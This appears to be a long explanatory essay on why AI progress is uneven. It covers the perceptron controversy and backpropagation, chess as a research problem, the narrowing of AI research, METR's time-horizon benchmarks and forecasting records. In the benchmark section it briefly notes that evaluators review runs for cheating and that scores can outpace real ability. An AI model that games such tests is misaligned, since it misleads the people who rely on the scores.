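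Users also don't have to inspect every result. A factory tests a sample of its products, and passengers rely on a robotaxi fleet's record without reviewing each trip. If an expert charges $100 per check and checks one result in 20, the average cost is $5 per result. Sampling can estimate how often a system fails but won't catch most individual failures, so it suits work where a single error does limited harm. The estimate is also reliable only if later tasks and software resemble the ones sampled, but AI companies replace their models every few months.

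The cost of automation falls faster for some kinds of work than for others. A household robot needs motors, repairs and demonstrations that someone has to record, and none of these gets cheaper as fast as tokens do. For such work, the bottleneck is still getting a machine to produce a result, which people could then easily check.

Catalini and colleagues predict that, in the longer term, firms that automate routine work may have too few experts to check AI's output, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it. This is plausible, but AI could also make training faster, and they themselves expect simulated practice to help people reach mastery sooner. If it does, the number of capable checkers could grow even as traditional junior jobs disappear.

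## Funding, reputation and the methods that were neglected

In the second half of the 1960s, most American AI researchers gave up on neural networks, the method behind nearly every leading system today, and few returned until about 1986. If they left because of money and reputation, human bias held AI back for a long time, but if they left because nobody could make the networks work, the delay was mainly technical.

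### One or the other but not both

In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns to sort inputs into classes. His Mark 1 machine had a grid of 400 sensors, 512 "association" units that each received signals from at most 40 sensors, and eight output units. Training changed only the connections between the association units and the outputs, so researchers now call it a single-layer network. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of those connections could do a task, his training procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

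For some tasks no such setting exists. Take a network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and one output unit. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold *t*. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it switches on only when both inputs are on. But no choice of numbers makes it switch on for "one or the other but not both", a function called exclusive-or. The unit has to stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. It has to switch on for either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*. Then

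*w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*,

and the unit also switches on when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. If the output unit has weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, its total is 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are. Specialists knew this early. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or as its example. Hawkins wrote that networks with several layers could compute any such function, but that nobody had a general rule for training the middle units.

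### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT were leading figures in symbolic AI, which tries to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) covered much more than exclusive-or. They assumed that each association unit receives input from only a small part of the picture, since a unit that received all of it could do the whole task by itself. They then asked how much of the picture each unit would need to receive for a perceptron to do particular tasks.

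Telling whether a picture has an odd or even number of dark points requires at least one unit that takes input from every point. Telling whether a figure is in one piece requires units that take input from more points as the picture grows, and on a 100 by 100 grid each unit needs many hundreds.

When each unit takes input from only a small circle, the proof resembles the one for exclusive-or. Suppose a long figure is in two pieces, and a particular change at either end would join them, but making both changes would leave the figure in two pieces. Let *T* be the perceptron's total for the original figure, and let the left and right changes add *L* and *R*. No unit takes input from both ends, so making both changes gives a total of *T* + *L* + *R*. If the perceptron answers "one piece" for totals above zero, it needs *T* ≤ 0, *T* + *L* > 0 and *T* + *R* > 0. The first and last conditions make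 *R* positive, so *T* + *L* + *R* is also above zero, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as one piece.

All of this concerned networks with one trainable layer. Minsky and Papert offered only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for deeper networks, and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They added that someone might still discover a powerful theorem about training such networks.

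David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people also can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. This was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision but a weak one for an engineer, because an ordinary computer program could do both tasks easily. Block argued more convincingly that Rosenblatt's group had only ever regarded the single layer as a first step.

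### Why the first researchers stopped

By the time the book came out, two of the three main American projects had already ended. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had spent years trying to train networks with several layers. He told Olazaran, in roughly these words, "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and he thought this failure was why he stopped. His training method for single layers worked well in antennas and signal filters, so the group moved to those. The team at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding for neural networks in 1966 and turned to a robot controlled by symbolic AI. Nils Nilsson, who worked on that robot, gives the same explanation as Widrow. He says in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that neural networks fell out of favour mainly because no one could work out how to train more than one layer.

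Rosenblatt had himself listed the perceptron's problems in 1962, including the lack of a good way to train earlier layers and the difficulty of separating a figure from its background. He carried on with his research, but he needed money for larger machines and could not get it. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, then made grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. ARPA (later DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. One estimate is that ARPA supplied about 75% of American funding for AI between 1964 and 1974, so its choice mattered more than any other funder's. From 1970, a new law also required military research to show a direct military use. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

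Minsky and Papert had motives beyond mathematics. Minsky told Olazaran that they set out to work out what neural network machines could do when researchers in the field had been trying to get money for bigger ones without seeming to get anywhere. Minsky and Rosenblatt had gone to the same high school, and other researchers remembered their public quarrels as entertainment.

### How a limited proof became a general verdict

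*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the proofs did not settle the matter by themselves. Symbolic AI was gaining money, laboratories and authority at the same time, and this led people to read the proofs as showing that neural networks in general were a dead end. Symbolic AI also had the computers, since a few ARPA-funded centres controlled much of the access to them. Once people accepted the verdict against neural networks, it reinforced itself. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific rival theories as evidence for their own, but few people were then being paid to develop a rival.

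Accounts of why perceptron research declined changed as symbolic AI and neural networks gained or lost favour. In 1981 Minsky told a journalist that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". After interest in neural networks revived, a 1988 DARPA study blamed the book, *Perceptrons*, for the agency's decision to abandon them. Both accounts overstate the book's effect, because Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute team had stopped working on neural networks years earlier. Minsky also left out ARPA's preference for symbolic AI, which the DARPA study mentions.

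In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research for *Perceptrons*, the book he wrote with Minsky, and said they had thought that work on neural networks was wasting money and effort. He also wrote that they had demonstrated much less than people believed, because the limits they found applied to one-layer networks, and that more than half of the book described surprising things perceptrons could do. He blamed the misreading on a habit in AI of looking for a single mechanism that could explain all intelligence, which led people to treat a detailed study of one mechanism's strengths and weaknesses as a judgment for or against it.

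Papert had an interest in softening the story by then, because the method he had criticised was succeeding. But he still thought the revival might be "built on quicksand", since its examples were tiny and nobody had shown that the networks would work at a realistic size. This worry was reasonable in 1988 but turned out to be wrong.

Olazaran's evidence is better than the theory he uses to interpret it. He follows a school of sociology which holds that technical superiority is the result of a settled controversy and so can't be its cause. This premise rules out the conclusion that neural networks lost because they didn't work, whatever the records contain. His interviews with Widrow suggest that this was a large part of the reason. They also suggest that researchers left because the networks failed, and that money and reputation better explain why so few came back.

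Citation counts let us check the dates without relying on anyone's memory. In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) searched a large database of scientific publications for terms typical of each approach, such as "expert system" for symbolic AI and "perceptron" for neural networks. They found about 65,500 publications on symbolic AI and 106,300 on neural networks, and compared how often other work cited each group from 1935 to 2005. Symbolic AI gradually pulled ahead in citations from the early 1960s, and neural networks clearly led again from the mid-1990s.

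Symbolic AI therefore took the lead well before *Perceptrons* appeared, which fits Olazaran's dates. The recovery of neural networks is harder to interpret. The search terms would also match papers by chemists who used a neural network to analyse measurements, so the later lead may reflect the method's popularity as a tool outside AI. Within computer vision, neural networks still had a poor reputation in 2012. A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when a neural network won that year's image-recognition contest, leading specialists objected that such a method couldn't work. By the same account, Yann LeCun, who had developed networks of this kind in the 1980s, told those present that the winning network was essentially the same as his.

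### The repeated invention of backpropagation

The missing training rule was backpropagation. After the network produces an answer, the procedure calculates each output unit's error and passes it backwards. A middle unit's share of the error depends on how strongly it influenced each output. Suppose a middle unit connects to two outputs with weights of 2 and −1, and the outputs have error signals of 0.3 and 0.1. The unit receives 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The procedure multiplies this by how sensitive the unit currently is to its inputs and uses the result to adjust the weights leading into it.

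Neural network units in the 1960s were either fully on or fully off. A slight change to a weight usually had no effect, and otherwise it flipped the unit completely, so there was no useful sensitivity to measure. The solution was to let units switch on gradually. Terrence Sejnowski, who built one of the first successful applications, told Olazaran that this very small change in the assumptions made an enormous difference to the mathematics.

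Several people found all or part of the method separately.

| Year | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Rosenblatt | Described a "back-propagating" correction of errors but had no theory of how well it would work |
| 1969 | Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho | Published a mathematically similar method for controlling machines |
| 1971–1974 | Paul Werbos | Developed the method as a doctoral student and proposed it for neural networks |
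| 1985 | David Parker; Yann LeCun | Worked out similar methods for neural networks, in the United States and France |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Published the version that other researchers took up |

Werbos's experience is the best evidence that reputation delayed backpropagation. He told Olazaran that in 1970 or 1971 he took the idea to Minsky and explained that it got around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, but Minsky was not interested. Werbos's committee at Harvard then decided that a paper on training multilayer perceptrons was not enough for a doctorate, and he ended up applying the method to political forecasting. In 1981 he asked for support to try it on neural networks and again failed to get any.

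Minsky brought up this meeting himself when Olazaran interviewed him, which supports the account, since people who feel overlooked don't always remember such meetings accurately. He still thought the idea was "not a good discovery". His technical objections were that it learned slowly, that it could get stuck on a poor solution, and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. The first two were accurate. In the 1986 experiments, a tiny network needed 2,232 presentations to learn exclusive-or, and a slightly larger one needed 45,200 to learn to tell whether four inputs contained an odd or even number of ones. Minsky was wrong to think these faults made the method useless.

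### What more money could have changed

Papert claimed that the demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He meant this as a criticism, since it implied that nothing important had changed except intellectual fashion. If he was right, the field wasted about 15 years.

NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986, allows a rough test. It learned to pronounce written English from a set of 1,024 words. Its 203 input units, 80 middle units and 26 output units had

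203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320

connections between them. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per connection for each example, so 50,000 training cycles come to about 5.5 billion operations. This took roughly 12 hours on a VAX, a common laboratory computer of the time. The fastest machines of the late 1960s could do at least a million such operations a second and would have finished in about an hour and a half. Even if the count is five times too low, the job would have run overnight. Such machines cost millions of dollars, but a slower computer could have done the work in days.

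So Papert was right about small networks, but they may not have changed anyone's mind. After training, NETtalk correctly pronounced 78% of new text from the same speaker, but DECtalk, a commercial system with hand-written rules, did better. Researchers were impressed in 1986 because NETtalk had learned so much in one summer. A sponsor in 1970 who wanted a working product might reasonably have preferred hand-written rules.

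The vision network that won in 2012, by contrast, had 60 million weights and went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. At six operations per weight for each picture, training took at least 39 quadrillion operations, and the true figure is much higher because the network uses many of its weights repeatedly on each picture. A machine doing a million operations a second would need more than 1,200 years. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, the 1970 price of such a machine would not have bought one that could finish within a year until about 1990 at the earliest. Nobody had a million labelled digital photographs in 1990 either.

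Money also can't guarantee that someone will have the right idea. Widrow's group had funding but still failed to train networks with several layers. Denicoff told Olazaran that it was "too easy an answer" to say that Rosenblatt would have succeeded with more money, because in his experience most of a programme's progress came in its first few years. In Europe, symbolic AI was less dominant and research on neural networks remained relatively strong through the 1970s. Backpropagation was not widely adopted any earlier there, although many of the researchers were trying to understand the brain and may not have been looking for it.

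The neglect probably delayed small applications of neural networks by about 12 to 15 years, the time between Werbos's work and the 1986 paper. Preventing it need not have been expensive. A grant of $50,000 a year for 15 years comes to $750,000, and the researchers who published backpropagation in 1986 had received early support from the Office of Naval Research and a private foundation. The 2012 result in image recognition could not have come in the 1970s, because it required graphics chips and a large set of labelled pictures. Better funding and a better reputation might have brought it forward by only a few years.

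Funding also returned after researchers did. The number of people working on neural networks rose from about 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988, by one count that Olazaran cites. DARPA started its study in late 1987 and eventually approved $33 million, after a proposal for $390 million. Official approval made the field respectable, but a method that worked had already drawn people in.

### Chess as a chosen problem

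While neural networks were short of money, computer chess had plenty of attention. In *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the historian Nathan Ensmenger examined the common comparison between chess and *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is cheap and breeds quickly. Chess had prestige, and it was convenient in much the same way. Its rules are exact, a computer can store a position easily, and games against people provide a ready measure of skill.

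Ensmenger argued that using chess as the fruit fly of AI research had unplanned consequences. Chess suits minimax search, which assumes that each player will always choose the best move available. Programs won more games when they looked further ahead, so their makers concentrated on searching deeper and faster. They learned much less about how a human player notices the two or three moves worth considering. By Ensmenger's standard, chess was a poor fruit fly, because the work produced strong chess programs but relatively little knowledge about intelligence in general.

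The choice of game affected both which methods looked promising and how much progress researchers could make. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering some 1.5 million sequences. Go allows about 250 moves, which makes nearly 4 billion sequences. If researchers had adopted Go as their standard problem, they would have quickly found that plain search was hopeless, and might have worked harder on recognising patterns. With the computers of 1970, however, they would probably have made very little progress and lost their funding. Chess appealed to researchers partly because people admired it and partly because they could make visible progress on it with the available machines, so bias does not fully explain its popularity.

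### A narrower field

Neural networks now hold the position that symbolic AI once had. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos tried to determine whether the field had become less varied. They used a program to identify the topics of AI papers in a large online archive, then calculated how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different those topics were.

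One measure of this kind takes every pair of topics, multiplies their shares of all papers by the distance between them, and adds up the results. Suppose half of all papers apply neural networks to pictures and half apply them to text, and the distance between these similar topics is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pair is counted in both orders, so diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the second half were about logical reasoning instead, at a distance of 0.9, diversity would be 0.45. A field with many topics can therefore still score low if they are close together.

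Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in the years before their study, even though the number of papers grew quickly. Research involving companies was less diverse than university research and received more citations. Companies concentrated on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and needs a lot of data and compute. They did less work on other methods, applications such as health, and AI's effects on society. The study predates the boom in language models that began in 2022, so it can't show how much further the field has narrowed since.

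It was sensible for researchers to narrow their work somewhat after deep learning had beaten its rivals at recognising pictures and speech. Companies also own the large computers and data collections that deep learning needs, so they would specialise in it even without any prejudice against the alternatives. Success at recognising pictures is a much weaker reason to do less research on health or social effects, and the companies' commercial priorities are a more likely explanation for the neglect of those subjects.

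A choice can also be sensible for each researcher and bad for the field. Suppose a neglected method has a 5% chance of producing benefits worth 100 times the cost of testing it. On average the test returns five times its cost, so somebody should run it. But a doctoral student who runs it has a 95% chance of finishing with nothing to show, and if it works, most of the benefit goes to other people. If every student makes the safe choice, nobody tests the method, and later researchers may find no papers on it and assume it failed.

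The size of a field's majority is therefore weak evidence of bias. How the field treats the few who disagree is better evidence. In 1966, after several funded teams had failed to train deeper networks, it was reasonable to move most of the money elsewhere, but it was much less reasonable to turn Werbos away in the 1970s, when he had an answer to the specific problem that had stopped them and testing it would have cost very little. A similar check today would be to find people who claim to have solved a known weakness of an unfashionable method, and see whether they can get enough compute for a fair trial. The amount needed has grown enormously, because small trials no longer persuade researchers who expect to see a method work at the scale of the leading models.

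## How the choice of tests and products shapes measured progress

The tests researchers use partly determine whether an unfashionable method gets a fair trial. Benchmarks measure progress but also influence what people work on next. Companies' product choices have a similar effect, with far more money behind them.

### How a test becomes a target

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant that handles customers' complaints well. Good handling is hard to measure, so its engineers collect 500 old complaints and count how often the assistant chooses the right refund. This score leaves out whether the customer felt insulted. The engineers keep whatever changes raise it, and rivals publish their own scores. Soon the easiest way to raise the score is to train on thousands of similar refund decisions. The score will then probably rise faster than the quality of the service, even if nobody cheats.

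Tests that are cheap to score have the most influence, because developers can run them often. The evaluation group METR typically runs a model six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Paying experts to judge that many runs of every new model would be very expensive, so METR chooses tasks that a program can score. People still review suspicious runs for cheating.

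Automatic scoring also makes a task useful for training, as verifier's law implies. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind its time horizons wrote that a benchmark with automatic scoring can therefore avoid overstating real-world ability only if its tasks are more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, and that this is hard to achieve.

METR also found that agents' performance fell substantially when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests alone. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that no colleague would accept it. The drop is good evidence that automatic tests overstate the models' ability, because it comes from how people judge the work.

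Benchmark makers also choose tasks by how hard they are at the time. According to the January note, METR, like most developers, mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. This is sensible because a test that every model fails can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. But scores on new benchmarks then tend to rise quickly, partly because their makers chose tasks that were about to become possible. Like the tasks in Narayanan's neglected groups, a task that looks 20 years away seldom gets a benchmark.

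### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon and reported that it was doubling every seven months, based on 170 software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether other kinds of work showed a similar trend. It used nine existing benchmarks with published scores for many models and some estimate of how long each task takes people.

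The method assumes that a model succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor. On METR's own tasks that factor was about 1.82. If a task is *d* doublings longer than the horizon, the chance of success is

1/(1 + 1.82ᵈ).

A model with a one-hour horizon therefore has about a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task, which is two doublings longer, and a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute one.

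Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to find the horizon that would produce it. On a benchmark with three tasks that take people 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, a model with a one-hour horizon would average 50%, so a score of 50% implies a horizon of one hour. A score of 80% implies about 6.8 hours, which is longer than any task in the benchmark. If each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by 3.3, the same 80% would imply only 3.9 hours. Where METR lacked the data to estimate this factor, it assumed the value from its own tasks, so some of the horizons could be far off.

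In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through menus on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Doubling every four months for two years gives a 64-fold increase, so models were about two years behind in computer use. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, had reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying code.

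Tesla's driving system improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR measured it differently, using drivers' reports of how far the car went before they had to take over. It converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If drivers have to take over once an hour on average, at random moments, the car will complete a 42-minute drive without help half the time. Tesla owners may use the system mainly where they expect it to work well, which would make it look better than it is. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead but lacked the data to include it, so the 20-month figure describes only Tesla's system, not self-driving cars in general.

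A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for the model, and this isn't always true. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its accuracy would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs, so price was no better as a measure of difficulty.

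METR warned that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to improve on than real work. It added that people might create benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon, in which case a comparison of benchmarks would miss the fields where progress is slow. The benchmarks barely covered management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

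Tesla's system improved the slowest, and it was the only one measured on ordinary roads rather than on benchmarks. This is what we would expect if benchmarks exaggerate the speed of progress, but a single case can't show that they do. Driving is also physical work where failures are dangerous, which could also explain the slower improvement.

### Longer tasks and less certain numbers

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had to estimate the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

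METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, which it reported on in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 24 times the roughly 100 minutes that METR had found for software in 2025.

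The trend is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The same proportional increase in horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

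The new tests included work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an improvement on models from a year earlier, which were "clearly below the bar".

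Figures from inside AI companies suggest that models perform much worse on ordinary work than on tests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reported in November that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks if the factor of 1.82 still holds. The comparison is rough because the agents may have used several models, and real assignments can be vague or even impossible. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that at 80% reliability, horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates are also uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of ability.

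Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models some of its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index, met the standard it expects of an employee. These results strongly suggest that benchmarks overstate how much work models can do on their own. They are weaker evidence about the rate of improvement, because the measured doubling time would still be correct if a benchmark exaggerated ability by the same proportion every year.

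### Work tasks from a government list

Researchers can avoid choosing tasks that suit a benchmark by starting from a list compiled for another purpose. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and the tasks they involve. The MIT team wrote specific examples of more than 6,000 tasks and had five of 41 language models attempt each example. People with experience of the work then gave over 60,000 ratings, from 1 to 9, of how a manager would view the answers. A score of 7 or more meant the answer was good enough to use without edits.

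Across all models, 60% of answers met this standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The best models' success rate on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times longer lowered models' success rate by only 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to 53.4%. When they reanalysed the data of Kwa and colleagues, they found a relationship four times as steep, which implies a drop from 60% to about 34%. They think success fell more slowly on their own tasks because those tasks were less clear-cut than finding a bug or coding a known algorithm. The 700-word limit on answers may also have contributed, because a rater who reads a page or two may not notice everything wrong with the answer to a week-long task.

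The flat curve makes doubling times misleading. On this curve, making a task about 43 times shorter raises the success rate only from 60% to 70%, so gaining those ten percentage points in 15 months means the time horizon doubles about every 2.7 months. With the steeper curve from METR's data, the same gain would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues report the 2.7-month figure but prefer to measure progress by success rates. Their caution also applies to METR's comparison, since two fields with the same doubling time may be improving at very different rates in practice.

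Language models' average success rate ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. Before the study began, the researchers had GPT-4 discard any task where a language model was unlikely to save at least 10% of a worker's time, which removed purely physical work. The tasks left for mechanics involved text, such as writing up a fault, so the higher score does not mean that models are better at a mechanic's job than at a lawyer's. If only three of a job's 20 tasks remained, a 69% success rate on those three would amount to about 10% of the job.

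The study can therefore show that performance on text-based work is fairly even across occupations, at least when the prompt contains all the necessary information. But the filter removed the tasks on which language models would do worst, so the results can't show how uneven AI is across all work. They could not include the contrast between proving theorems and folding laundry, for example.

Models scored only 55.6% on tasks from computer and mathematical jobs, below the overall average, although companies have put much effort into both subjects. This was partly because the tasks were unusually long. The models also could not open files or run programs, so they could not test their code and fix it. If much of their strength in programming comes from automatic tests, removing those tests should lower their scores most there. The study wasn't designed to check this, but its results are consistent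 with it.

### Three reasons to work on code

AI companies have at least three good reasons to concentrate on programming, and the first is that customers will pay for programming tools. If a tool saves 20 minutes a day for a programmer who costs $100 an hour, it is worth about $700 a month to the employer. GitHub's Copilot is one such tool, and customers can start using it without buying any machinery.

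Coding agents also help AI companies develop their next models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's researchers use them throughout the day, write code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use agents that cost as much as $23,000 a day. That may be a reasonable price for reaching the next model sooner, though it would be extravagant for ordinary software.

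The strongest outside estimate of this benefit comes from METR, which concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers speed up, which suggests that it considers such gains commercially valuable.

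The remaining, technical reason is that engineers can test code automatically, which makes it easy for models to practise on code and for users to reject bad results. Automatic testing also raises what customers will pay, because a program that passes its tests needs less of an expert's time. Spending on code therefore depends partly on how easy code is to check, so the two are not independent causes.

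### Separating money from ease of checking

We can't tell from programming which of these causes matters most, because all of them are present there. Tasks that are easy to check but attract little investment are more useful evidence, as are tasks that companies badly want to automate but can't check automatically.

| Task | Automatic check | Companies' motive to improve it | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
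| Programming | Good for many tasks | Strong | Rapid progress |
| Proving theorems | Excellent | Prestige and research, but few paying customers | Rapid progress |
| Designing AI evaluations | None | Strong | Poor, but improving |
| Counting zeros in a large grid | Perfect | Very weak | Poor |

Few customers buy proofs, yet models have advanced as dramatically in mathematics as in programming, which suggests that rapid progress doesn't require a large market. Money may still matter, since AI companies have spent heavily on mathematical reasoning, for the prestige and probably because they expect it to help with other work.

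Counting the zeros in a grid is a clearer example of a task that is easy to check but that developers have done little to improve. *Artificial Effort* found that language models did it badly, although a one-line program can do it correctly. An automatic check evidently doesn't improve a model unless somebody uses it for training. Developers have little reason to do so here, since a model that can run programs can use one to count the zeros. An experimenter could test whether the failures come from neglect or difficulty by generating a million grids and training a small model on them. If the model quickly learned to count and also handled larger grids, the earlier failures would mostly reflect what developers had chosen to work on. If it still failed, the cause would more likely be technical.

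Research judgment is the best example of a well-funded task without a verifier. AI companies want to automate their own research, so they have a strong motive to teach models which experiments are worth running. But nobody can score such choices in seconds, and models are much worse at them than at programming. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and the models in the TASTE study could barely choose the better of two research proposals. Since companies have a strong motive to improve both research judgment and programming, the gap between the two is fairly good evidence that ease of checking matters separately from motive. Self-driving cars also fit, since companies spent billions of dollars on them and progress was slow where testing was slow, but the danger of each failure makes that comparison less clean.

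Legal work is a weaker example. Lawyers' fees give AI companies a good reason to automate legal work, and it had the lowest success rate in the MIT study. But that rate is based on only 600 ratings, and models may do badly because legal tasks require unusual precision.

Models went from clearly inadequate to borderline at designing evaluations in about a year, although the task has no automatic score. This complicates the argument that automatic checking drives progress. Skills from mathematics and programming may have carried over, or companies may have paid experts to judge more of the models' work during training. If they paid experts, money can partly make up for the lack of automatic checking, though at a much higher price per attempt.

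OpenAI's internal results show that neither commercial motive nor ease of testing explains performance on individual tasks well. Its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. The company has a strong motive to improve at both, and engineers can test and time inference code automatically. But a test can show that code is too slow without showing how to make it faster.

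## Which forecasts were too slow and which too fast

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, speaking also for Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Early forecasts for machine translation were similarly confident. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating about sixty Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machines might produce useful translations in important fields within five years, or perhaps three. Twelve years after the demonstration, a committee advising the American government saw no such prospect, and most of the funding ended.

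Forecasts about Go were too slow. Soon after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that computers might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed it would take another ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

People remember these predictions because they were so wrong, which makes them a poor guide to how accurate forecasters usually are. Better evidence comes from large groups who wrote down probabilities or dates in advance, on questions where somebody later checked the answers.

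### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a contest between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, climate and other subjects, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI: scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages), and the date of a gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad.

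| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups' forecasts were too slow, the superforecasters' much more so. The four errors are linked. Better language models raised all four results, so anyone who underestimated those models forecast too little progress on every question.

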